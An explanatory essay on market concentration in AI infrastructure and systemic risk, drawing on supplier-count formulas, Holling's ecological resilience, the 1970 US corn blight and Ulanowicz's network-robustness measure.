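# Efficiency and resilience in concentrated AI infrastructure

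## What efficiency, resilience and concentration mean for AI

AI infrastructure is the chain of goods and services that an organisation needs to use an AI system: chips, the data centres that house them, rented computing, and trained models. At several points in that chain, a handful of companies do most of the business, which economists call concentration. Concentration often makes things cheaper, but it also means that a single fault can reach many users at once. AI safety researchers now argue that concentration in AI is adding to systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails rather than just one of its members.

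Market shares alone are not enough to determine whether they are right. Five suppliers that all fail for the same reason protect a customer no better than one does. An outage that engineers repair within hours also does a different kind of harm from the loss of a skill, factory or competitor that would take years to rebuild.

### The layers of supply

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors that AI runs on. Manufacturers make the chips, and very few of them make advanced ones. Data-centre owners buy the chips in bulk and keep them powered and cooled, and cloud companies rent out the resulting computing power by the hour. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models and then sell access to them. Banks, hospitals, employers and software firms use the models to make decisions. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips,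 owns data centres, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, so newer chips count for more than older ones. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia, so some of the concentration in the chip layer carries over to data centres.

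The cloud layer is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), using figures from the analysts Synergy Research Group, reports that Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives their combined share as 63% a year earlier, and 62% and 61% in the two years before that. The combined share has barely changed while the market more than doubled. These figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI.

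Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report on what businesses spend on AI, estimates each developer's share of company spending on API access, the paid connection through which a customer's software calls a model. Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, as 岳 (2026) reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* for a Chinese business newspaper. The year before, the three had 40%, 27% and 21%. Their joint share therefore rose from 88% to 95%, even though Google's fell by more than half. The accompanying survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers in the United States. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with some care.

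Measures of concentration also depend on what is counted. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, took only 4% of US companies' model spending but handled 19% of their tokens, the small chunks of text in which developers measure use, because they cost about a fifth as much per token. Spending therefore overstates how much of the work runs through the leading three. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) counts users instead, and finds that 68% of the enterprises surveyed run Google's cloud or its Gemini models in production, against 41% for OpenAI. Google ranks third by API spending but first by this count, partly because the question combines its cloud with its models. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least some organisations already use more than one supplier.

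The layers also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) records that by September 2026 the rocket and AI company SpaceX was renting capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A business that buys from Anthropic and keeps Google's Gemini as its backup may therefore rely on one company's data centres for both. The overlap is only partial, because the two largest developers rent mostly from different clouds. Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers, so a large share at the data-centre layer does not translate directly into a large share of the world's models.

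### Counting suppliers

The effective number of suppliers reflects how unevenly firms divide a market, which a combined share such as "three firms have 95%" does not show. It is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same measured concentration as the real, unequal ones. It has two common forms.

The first is one divided by the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. With shares of 50, 30 and 20%, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They sum to 0.38, and 1 ÷ 0.38 is about 2.6. The sum of squares is also the chance that two dollars of spending picked at random went to the same supplier, which is roughly the chance that one supplier's fault affects both.

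The second form is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be in guessing which supplier received a random dollar. The calculation multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results, reverses the sign, and raises e to that power. The same three shares give an entropy of 1.03 and an effective number of 2.8. Both forms give exactly three when three suppliers have equal shares. The entropy form gives more weight to small suppliers, because the first form squares each share, which reduces a share of 1% to almost nothing.

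Here are both forms for the shares above. Where the split of a market's unnamed remainder affects the result, the most and least fragmented cases are both shown.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | One over the sum of squares | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres (AI computing owned, end of 2025) | five firms, 71% | below 9 | not calculable from published shares |
| Clouds (spending, third quarter of 2026) | three firms, 61% | 7.3 | 13 or more |
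| Models (company API spending, 2026) | three firms, 95% | 2.4 to 2.5 | 2.9 or more |

A year earlier the model layer stood at about 3.5 in the first form, so it has since lost the equivalent of one supplier. The two forms differ widely for the cloud layer, where the many firms with around 1% each barely change the first but nearly double the second. The first form is better for estimating how far a fault at a big supplier is likely to spread. The second is more informative about whether alternatives exist that could grow if a big supplier disappeared, though a firm with 1% of the market cannot quickly take over a quarter of it.

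Neither formula accounts for whether suppliers fail together. Four equal developers renting space in the same building have an effective number of four, but a fire there would stop all of them.

### Why concentration saves money

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once whether ten people use the model or a billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On either trend, the largest training runs pass a billion dollars by 2027. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and ten million customers want one. A single developer must recover $100 from each customer. If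 five developers each train their own model and split the customers evenly, they must recover $500 from each, and the extra $4 billion buys four more models of much the same quality. Menlo's estimates, reported by 岳, suggest that this cost is heavy in practice, with the industry spending at a rate of $102.5 billion a year on developing models while businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI.

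A second saving comes from needing less spare capacity. Demand for computing varies, so a supplier that never wants to turn customers away has to own more machines than it needs on an average day. When many customers share the same machines, their peaks and troughs partly cancel out, and the supplier needs a smaller margin.

Suppose 100 users each have a mean demand of 1 unit, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far demand strays from its mean) of 1 unit, and each supplier builds capacity equal to the mean plus three standard deviations. A user with private machines needs 1 + 3 = 4 units, so 100 of them need 400. If all 100 share one pool, their means add up to 100. If their demands are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up to 100, so the standard deviation of total demand is the square root of 100, which is 10. The pool therefore needs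 100 + (3 × 10) = 130 units, less than a third of what the users would need with private machines.

What happens with four suppliers? Each serves 25 users, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, and needs 40 units. Together they need 160. In general, k equal pools need 100 + 30√k. Nearly all the saving comes early: going from 100 private systems to four pools saves 240 units, and merging the four into one saves only 30 more. Pooling is therefore a strong argument against every user running its own machines and a fairly weak one for monopoly. (The 160 units cover swings in demand only. Covering the loss of one of the four suppliers takes further capacity.)

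The savings from pooling depend heavily on the assumption that users' demands are independent. If everyone's demand rises on the same weekday morning, the peaks no longer cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two users, one pool needs about 199 units and four pools need about 211. With perfect correlation, pooling saves nothing. Pooling also changes how shortages occur. Private systems run short one at a time, on unrelated days, but when demand on the single pool passes 130 units, no user has spare capacity.

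In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said that their GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, sit idle at least half the time. That fits the example, in which private machines are idle 75% of the time on average and pooled ones 23%. The survey is weak support at best, because respondents were estimating and GPUs can sit idle because of bad scheduling or over-buying rather than a lack of pooling.

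### Two kinds of resilience

In engineering, redundancy means spare capacity, or duplicate parts that can take over when one fails. In the pooling example, it is a cost to cut. Whether cutting it weakens the system depends on what one means by resilience. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, by the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), distinguishes the constancy of a system's behaviour from its persistence. A population can fluctuate widely for centuries and survive, or hold steady until it collapses. One of Holling's cases was a small crater lake in Italy whose biological productivity stayed at the same low level while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built a road nearby, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake quickly shifted into a different condition.

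*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave the two ideas their current names. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different state. If the system is a ball in a bowl, the steepness of the sides determines how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom, and the height of the rim determines how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the edge. A bowl with steep sides may have a low rim, and a system that recovers quickly from small disturbances may likewise be unable to absorb a large one.

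Holling's best example is the semi-arid grassland of eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds used to graze in short, intense bursts with long recoveries in between. Two groups of grasses grew there. One had deep roots and could survive both grazing and drought. The other turned sunlight into leaf more efficiently and made better fodder, but it kept its growth above ground and died in dry years. The productive grasses spread between bursts of grazing, and each burst cut them back, so neither group drove out the other.

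Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle, stocked at a steady, moderate level. Without the bursts of grazing, the productive grasses always had the advantage. Output rose, and by the ranchers' measure the system looked better every year until the next drought. But as the deep-rooted grasses dwindled, the soil held less water. The drought, which the old mixture of grasses could have survived, turned the land to woody shrubs. Removing the cattle would not bring the grass back, because the soil had changed too.

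The grassland lost diversity, meaning differences between parts that do the same job, because the less productive part looked like waste. A related case from eastern Canada also shows the effect on people who depend on the system. Forest managers there sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s. The pulp mills expanded because the trees survived, so a larger industry then depended on a forest more exposed to a severe outbreak.

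A tightly controlled system that can withstand only small disturbances can still last a long time if something keeps working to hold it near its stable state. Holling's example is warm-blooded animals. Cold-blooded land animals can live across a range of internal temperatures of about 40 degrees Celsius, while birds and mammals can live across only about 20. Their tolerance has narrowed, as the theory predicts, but they have flourished anyway. Regulating their temperature this way means they burn about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals.

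For AI, the engineering question is how soon a failed service recovers, and the ecological question is what is lost while the service works well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a case that falls between the two. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and settling queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Klarna slowed its hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and it started recruiting people again. As on the ranch, output rose in common cases while capacity for rare ones was lost, but Klarna could reverse the change, presumably because trained agents were still available to hire. If every large employer had made the same change ten years earlier, there might have been far fewer trained agents.

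Chin and colleagues also cite three randomised trials in which people practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fraction problems, they then solved 57%, while people who never had the assistant solved 73%. This is evidence that help can leave people worse at coping without it. The trials don't show a flip, because they measured performance when the help stopped but didn't test whether the skill returned later.

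### The claim that AI is becoming fragile

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". They argue that because the same few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors, a fault in one model can affect every application built on it, in several sectors at once. They add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways. If so, the effective number of suppliers overstates how much switching protects a customer.

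As evidence, the passage cites other research and includes a chart of where developers made notable models in 2024, 64.5% of them in the United States. The chart is more relevant to geography than to fragility, because the American bar would be the same if the models came from twenty developers with unrelated faults. The passage describes a plausible mechanism by which one model's fault could spread across sectors, but it doesn't describe an incident where this happened, or indicate how often it happens or how bad the results are.

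Chin and colleagues go further and treat concentration as a way humanity could lose control. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a wide enough variety of means to cope with obstacles. They argue that civilisation has had this variety because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. As people hand decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, mistakes that used to differ between human decision-makers are replaced by mistakes the models share.

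Their other evidence is of mixed quality. They cite Menlo's market figure of 88% for the three leading developers in 2025, since superseded by 95% for 2026. This establishes that there are few suppliers, but not whether their failures are linked. They also draw on ecology and research on financial networks for the principle that varied parts make a system more stable, and use the image of a single crop that one blight can destroy. These examples may or may not apply to software that a developer can patch overnight. For shared mistakes, they cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

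Their one recent incident is the weakest part. In March 2026, after Amazon had made its in-house coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers, its online store suffered several failures within days. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were to blame. Even if the documents are right, the incident shows that AI-written code can cause outages within the company that uses it. To support the claim under test, a fault would have to spread from a common supplier to many independent customers.

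In financial regulation, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes a closely related argument that concentration turns individually reasonable choices into a collective vulnerability. When each bank picks the best model, the banks together create a monoculture, a population of users who share one component and therefore its weaknesses. The paper also describes the infrastructure under the models as more concentrated than the models themselves. That is fair for the most advanced chips, but the spending figures indicate that clouds are less concentrated than models, with an effective number of about 7 for clouds and fewer than 3 for models.

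*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that greater automation need not make an economy less stable, provided there is redundancy, diversification and a reliable fallback. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, accepts that a flaw at one of three dominant developers could spread quickly. But it says the damage would be limited because each developer runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model on standby.

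The second point is a serious objection if it is true of most companies and if the standby works when they need it. How much a second supplier helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each of two developers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If every failure has a cause that hits both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, they are down together for about 88 hours a year, and the second contract does nothing to reduce downtime.

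## The 1970 corn blight: many seed brands, one shared trait

In 1970, American farmers could buy corn seed from dozens of companies, but one fungus still destroyed about 15% of the national harvest. Nearly all the seed shared a trait that made the plants sensitive to the fungus. Chin and colleagues use the image of a single crop and a single blight to describe AI, and the 1970 corn blight is the closest real case.

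### A trait that saved labour

A corn plant carries male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears. To produce hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and harvests seed from only one of them. Workers first have to pull the tassels off the seed-bearing plants, or those plants pollinate themselves and their offspring yield less. *Detasseling Doom* (Fessenden, 1957) put the workforce at about 125,000 people on the busiest day of the season. One firm hired more than 20,000 of them. Rain or a shortage of workers could lower the quality of the firm's seed.

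Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen. A breeder could add it to almost any inbred line by crossing sterile plants with that line for five to seven generations. Each cross replaced more of the genes in the nucleus with those of the chosen line, while the cytoplasm stayed the same. Companies could therefore keep their distinct hybrids and add the same cytoplasm to all of them.

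Seed companies at first had to mix in some ordinary seed, because a farmer's field still needed pollen. Typically, four of every six seed-bearing rows were male-sterile and two were normal, so about a third of the seed had normal cytoplasm. Breeders then introduced restorer genes through the male parent, which let the hybrid make pollen despite its cytoplasm, so the mixture was no longer needed. The normal seed had given some protection against disease, but this was accidental, and dropping it looked like a saving with no downside. By 1970, 85 to 90% of American corn carried the Texas trait (Bauer, *The Corn Blight Problem*, 1972).

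The gene responsible for the sterility makes a protein in the membrane of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* links this protein to both sterility and sensitivity to fungal toxins. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that when certain molecules bind to the protein, it opens pores in the membrane and the cell dies. One of the fungal toxins comes from race T, a strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Older strains of the fungus had done little harm in the United States.

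Counting brands would not have revealed the danger. Iowa farmers later sued about sixty seed companies, according to Doyle's *Altered Harvest* (1985), so there were many suppliers. But 85% of the crop had Texas cytoplasm and 15% had normal cytoplasm, which makes the effective number of cytoplasm types 1 ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 1.3. The Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker made the same point in the spring of 1970, in a statement that Shike reproduces in *When the Corn Died*. Hooker wrote that seed companies used many inbred lines, but that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform".

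### Warnings before 1970

Two breeders in the Philippines reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was damaging American lines with Texas cytoplasm. According to Doyle, Donald Duvick, a breeder at the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, suggested that the Philippine environment had weakened the plants. Doyle also reports that Hooker tested the same lines in Illinois in 1963 and found no difference between the two cytoplasms, because the test did not use race T.

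A second warning came from Wisconsin, where two plant pathologists were studying a different disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. One of the pathologists, Gayle Worf, recounts in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that he presented the result to seed producers in the autumn of 1968. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" after Worf suggested that producers return to normal cytoplasm for seed going to vulnerable land.

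*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) argues that the epidemic was unusually bad luck rather than a grievous error by the seed industry. That is fair for race T, which American breeders had not encountered when they adopted the trait. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the scale of the loss, because seed producers had heard direct evidence by 1968 that this cytoplasm could make corn vulnerable to disease, and most of the 1970 crop still had it.

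### The loss

Race T was in southern Florida by February 1970 and reached the Corn Belt in the summer, after farmers there had planted. *Results of the 1971 Corn Blight Watch Experiment* (MacDonald, Bauer and colleagues, 1972) says that the epidemic needed a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather to become widespread. Drought held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt. That is why the blight destroyed less than a sixth of the crop, even though nearly nine tenths of it carried the trait that made it susceptible. Some southern states lost more than half of their crop.

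The usual figure of 15% for the crop loss is approximate. In July the government forecast 83.1 bushels an acre, and farmers harvested 71.7, or 13.7% less. Drought caused part of that shortfall. Balint-Kurti and Pataky put the loss at 16%, while Shike's figure of 25% is well above the other estimates.

The blight probably cost more than the trait had saved. Doyle puts farmers' losses at about $1 billion. Fessenden's figure for national seed use was eight million bushels a year, and Doyle gives the 1969 price as $13.70 a bushel, so the country's corn seed cost around $110 million a year. By 1974, when companies were detasseling again, the price had risen to $25. Even if one credits the trait with that entire difference, which also includes inflation, it had saved about $90 million a year. At that rate, it would have taken eleven years to cover the losses from the blight, and companies had used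 the trait widely for less than ten. The seed companies also got the savings first, while farmers bore most of the loss.

### Why the crop recovered

Companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By spring 1971 there was enough resistant seed for about half the crop, according to MacDonald and colleagues. Doyle gives 23%, perhaps because that figure covers only newly produced seed, while Shike's "one-half" includes existing stocks and partly resistant seed. More of the resistant seed went to the areas that had suffered most, and companies sold susceptible seed in cooler, drier states.

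The 1971 harvest set a record for yield, but this was mostly luck. About 55% of the corn acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infection, and cool, dry weather in July and August kept it from getting worse. MacDonald and colleagues concluded that the blight would have developed at least as far as in 1970 if the summer had been warmer and wetter. Resistant seed did not become available to every farmer until 1972.

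Two planting seasons is quick for replacing most of a national crop, and the biology of the trait probably helped. A sterile plant cannot fertilise itself, so a company has to maintain a sterile line by crossing it with a fertile twin, which has the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. Seed companies therefore had to keep normal versions of their lines throughout the 1960s, even though they sold few of them. After the blight they could multiply those lines and send people back into the fields to pull tassels, a job they had always given to newly trained casual workers.

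Some hybrids also lacked Texas cytoplasm. Pioneer had not yet converted one of its new hybrids, and a young Pioneer scientist gave an Indiana family farm enough of the seed to plant 15 acres. Shike reports that the field stood out so clearly in 1970 that farmers drove from all over to see it. Meanwhile the government opened its grain reserves, and Doyle judges that the country's stocks could probably have covered two very bad years.

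*Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (Duvick, 1984) describes a deeper reserve in breeders' own collections. A survey of breeding programmes counted 454 corn hybrids on sale in 1980 and 7,642 more in advanced trials. Breeders said they usually found resistance to new pests among these well-adapted lines, without searching wild relatives or old farm varieties. Breeders had been widening their stocks in the decade between the blight and the survey, so these counts don't establish how large the reserve was in 1970. Duvick also worked for Pioneer, which had an interest in showing that modern breeding was safe.

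### What kind of diversity protects

The blight led many people to call for more genetic diversity in crops. Brown, in *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability* (1983), objected that diversity alone doesn't protect them. Brown was chairman of the seed company Pioneer, but the examples are strong. American chestnut trees varied widely in their genes, but they were all susceptible to a single fungus, which wiped out most of them in about two decades. In the early 1950s, a tropical rust spread through highly varied local corn in East Africa, and yields recovered only after breeders brought in resistant plants from the Caribbean and Mexico. To protect a crop, the variety has to be in the genes that determine how it reacts to the disease.

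Ecologists call the general form of this idea response diversity, which means that parts do the same job but react differently to the same disturbance. *Response Diversity, Ecosystem Change, and Resilience* (Elmqvist et al., 2003) describes this idea. Two seed brands with different nuclear genes but the same cytoplasm had no response diversity to race T, though they may have had plenty to drought. A system can be diverse against one threat and uniform against another. Hooker's 1963 test could not reveal the seeds' uniformity because it did not use race T.

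The insurance hypothesis of the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau (1999) explains how varied responses help. In their mathematical model, species respond differently to a changing environment, and adding species has two benefits. Total output fluctuates less because one species' good year offsets another's bad one. Average output can also rise if the species that suit current conditions expand and replace those that don't. Both benefits shrink as the species' responses become more alike. After 1970, seed companies produced a slow version of the second benefit by replacing Texas cytoplasm with normal cytoplasm.

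The first benefit has a simple formula. Suppose a system has n parts whose outputs each have variance V, and any two of them have correlation r, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together. The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances, nV, plus a covariance of rV for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Taking the average means dividing the total by n, which divides its variance by n²:

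Variance of the average = [nV + n(n − 1)rV] ÷ n² = V × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding parts shrinks only the second term. At r = 0.6, going from one part to three cuts the variance by 27%, to 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 of its original value. The first term stays at 0.6 no matter how many parts are added, so the cut can never exceed 40%.

| Correlation | Cut with 2 parts | Cut with 3 parts | Cut with 10 parts | Largest possible cut |
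|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 47% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 27% | 36% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Three parts with a correlation of 0.3 are steadier together than any number of parts with a correlation of 0.6. So once a buyer has two or three suppliers, it usually gains more by making them less alike than by adding another.

An important limitation of the formula is that r can change. In an ordinary year, soil and local weather raise the yields of some hybrids and lower those of others. The correlation between yields in those years would not have predicted 1970, when a shared weakness lowered most of them together. Correlations measured between language models call for the same caution, because they depend on the questions in the test.

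### How far the comparison with AI holds

The corn blight shows that competing suppliers can share a serious weakness because it comes with something that saves them all money. Overlapping training data and rented data centres could put AI developers in the same position. But corn differs from AI in ways that affect how a fault spreads and how long it lasts.

Race T was a fungus, and a fungus evolves against its host. *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (National Research Council, 1993) explains that a pest in a uniform crop has only one genetic type to overcome, and that planting the same type over large areas year after year gives new strains more opportunity to arise. Human attackers also adapt to their targets, unlike fires or software bugs. Someone looking for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards has more to gain from a model with a billion users than from one with a thousand,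 and can keep trying until something works. The blight is therefore a better comparison for deliberate attacks on AI than for accidents.

An AI model is easier to repair than a corn crop. A farmer who learned of the blight in July could not replant, and the seed companies needed at least one more growing season. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can patch it in hours, and every customer gets the new version at once. Concentration helps because only one company has to make the repair, while the corn industry had to change the output of dozens of firms. But a faulty update can reach everyone just as quickly, whereas the blight took months to travel north. Open models are more like seed already in the ground, because the developer cannot change copies that people have downloaded.

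A quick patch also requires someone to notice the fault and know how to fix it. Blighted corn was easy to see, and pathologists had identified the cause before most of the damage occurred, so the slow step was growing new seed. With AI, diagnosis may be the slow step. If a model wrongly rejects a few more loan applicants of one kind, each bank may see too few cases to recognise a pattern, and the error can continue for months. If the training data caused the error, the developer may have to retrain the model.

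Corn and AI also differ in their reserves. Sterility forced seed companies to keep fertile corn, but nothing similar forces AI companies to keep a different system in working order. Developers can store an old model cheaply, but it may share the new one's fault. A hospital also cannot stockpile next month's AI decisions the way the government stockpiled grain, so if the service stops, it needs another working model or staff who can still do the job.

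## A Florida food web: measuring efficiency against reserve

The corn crop recovered because seed companies still had other kinds of corn to fall back on. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to measure such alternatives before anyone needs them. The method works on any system in which something flows between parts, such as food in an ecosystem or money in an economy. It produces a ratio between 0 and 1, and they argue that the most durable systems have ratios near a particular value. If that were true of AI, a regulator could calculate how much concentration is too much.

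### Splitting a network's capacity in two

The method starts from a list of flows. Call the size of one flow f and the total of all flows T. Call everything that leaves the flow's source "out", and everything that enters its destination "in". Each of the following is a sum over all the flows:

Capacity = sum of f × log₂[T ÷ f]

Ascendency = sum of f × log₂[(f × T) ÷ (out × in)]

Reserve = sum of f × log₂[(out × in) ÷ f²]

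Capacity is the total flow multiplied by Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in the second form of the effective number of suppliers. It is large when a system has many flows of similar size. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Ascendency is the organised part of capacity. It reflects how well you can predict where a unit of flow went from where it came from. If every source sends everything to its own separate destination, the source fully determines the destination, and ascendency equals capacity. Reserve is the remaining uncertainty, which is high when units leaving the same place can take several routes. The two logarithms add up to log₂(T ÷ f), so ascendency and reserve always add up to capacity, and one's share can grow only if the other's shrinks.

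Ascendency is "efficiency" in the sense of tightly channelled flow, which is not the same as low cost. Reserve comes entirely from routes that already carry some flow, so it does not include stockpiles or spare capacity.

### Prawns, fish and alligators

In the cypress wetlands of southern Florida, carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. Ulanowicz and colleagues treat these five groups as a separate network and compare three cases. The first uses estimates of the real flows. In the second, the fish, which pass on carbon most efficiently, have displaced the turtles and snakes. In the third, the fish have died out, but the turtles and snakes still eat the prawns.

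| | All three routes | Fish only | Turtles and snakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow | 102.6 | 121.8 | 99.7 |
| Carbon reaching alligators | 12.2 | 31.4 | 9.3 |
| Ascendency | 53.9 | 100.3 | 44.5 |
| Reserve | 121.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Ascendency ÷ capacity | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Flows are in milligrams of carbon per square metre per year. With only the fish route left, ascendency nearly doubles and reserve falls to zero. The alligators get much more food than before, but if something kills the fish, they get nothing by this route. If the turtles and snakes are still there, losing the fish reduces total flow by only 3%, though reserve falls by almost half.

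That 3% understates the alligators' loss. Total flow counts carbon once when it leaves the prawns and again when it reaches the alligators. The published totals imply that about 90.4 units leave the prawns in every case, so the alligators' intake drops by about a quarter, from 12.2 to 9.3. The example also assumes that turtles and snakes can immediately eat everything the fish used to eat. It is an illustration with deliberately extreme cases, not an experiment in which someone removed the fish.

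Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009), in *Quantifying economic sustainability*, apply the example to economies. They compare the fish to the very large banks that the American government propped up in the financial crisis, because so much money flowed through them. In their view, streamlining a network automatically makes it less resilient, and rapid growth can hide the damage.

### The robustness curve

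Holling's ecological resilience, the size of disturbance a system can absorb, does not come with a unit of measurement. Ulanowicz and colleagues try to supply a score for something close to it. They argue that a network with hardly any ascendency lacks the organisation to keep going, while one with hardly any reserve breaks at the first new disturbance. Writing a for the ratio of ascendency to capacity, they define a network's fitness as

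F = −e × aᵇ × ln(aᵇ)

where e is about 2.718 and b is an adjustable parameter. F is 0 when a is 1, approaches 0 as a does, and reaches its maximum of 1 when a = e^(−1/b). Robustness is F multiplied by the total flow. With b at 1, the peak is at 1/e, or about 0.37. They chose a b of 1.288, which moves the peak to 0.46.

On this account, a network below the peak can safely streamline, and one above it needs more small parallel routes. Cone Spring, a much-studied ecosystem with a ratio of 0.42, illustrates this. Adding 8,000 kilocalories a year per square metre to its main food route, to imitate the effect of excess nutrients, raised the ratio to 0.53. After the addition, robustness increased most with extra flow along the small side routes, rather than along the main route as before.

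The value of b comes from the "window of vitality", a rectangle that encloses the ecosystems they plotted. One side of the rectangle is the effective number of links per part, which runs from 1 to 3.01. The other is the effective number of roles, roughly the levels of the food chain, which runs from 2 to 4.5. They put the peak of the curve at the centre of the rectangle, on the reasoning that systems far from every edge are probably the safest. (The paper prints the centre as 1.25 links per part. This must be a slip, since the midpoint is 2, and only 2 gives a peak of 0.46.)

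Three of the four edges have some justification. A network with less than one link per part falls into separate pieces, and an ecosystem needs at least two complementary roles, such as plants that make food and animals that consume it. The limit of 3.01 links comes from work by the physicist Robert May, who showed in 1972 that randomly connected systems tend to become less stable as they grow more diverse. But Ulanowicz and colleagues set the limit of 4.5 roles because none of the ecosystems came close to 5, and they admit that it is arbitrary. So b is a fitted parameter only in a loose sense. Nobody compared ecosystems that survived with ecosystems that collapsed to find the value that best distinguished them.

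The data come from 48 food webs that Zorach and Ulanowicz (2003) collected for *Quantifying the complexity of flow networks*. *Increasing Entropy* (Ulanowicz, 2009) reports that most of them cluster around 1/e, not 0.46. The webs with higher ratios were all ones that ecologists had drawn with only four to eight parts. Of the 17 webs with more than 12 parts, none had a fitness below 0.954 on the version of the curve that peaks at 1/e. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so any ratio from about 0.26 to 0.49 would reach that fitness, and the high scores don't show that the ratios cluster tightly.

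Ulanowicz (2013), in *Circumscribed Complexity in Ecological Networks*, reports that the ratios for larger food webs cluster around 0.40. A tidal marsh near the Crystal River in Florida, with 17 parts, has a ratio of 0.40, and Florida Bay, with 125 parts and 2,135 flows, has a ratio of 0.38. Ulanowicz says that no theory yet explains the observed value, and warns that estimates of individual flows can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

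Whether the peak is set at 0.37 or 0.46 determines whether the wetland's robustness falls or rises when the fish die. With the peak at 0.46, robustness rises from 92.8 to 98.0 because the ratio moves closer to the optimum, even though the alligators lose a quarter of their food and the network loses almost half its reserve. With the peak at 1/e (about 0.37), robustness falls slightly, from 101.1 to 99.4.

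### A toy AI network

Suppose that one buyer divides its AI work among three providers, and that all their answers go into one output, such as a bank's lending decisions. The work flows in two steps, from buyer to provider and from provider to output, so if the buyer has 1 unit of work, the total flow is 2. Ascendency is then always 2, however many providers there are, and reserve is twice the entropy of their shares. The ratio simplifies to

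Ascendency ÷ capacity = 1 ÷ (1 + H)

where H is the entropy of the shares in bits. With one provider, H is 0 and the ratio is 1.00, as in the wetland with only fish. With shares of 50, 30 and 20%, H is 1.49 and the ratio is 0.40.

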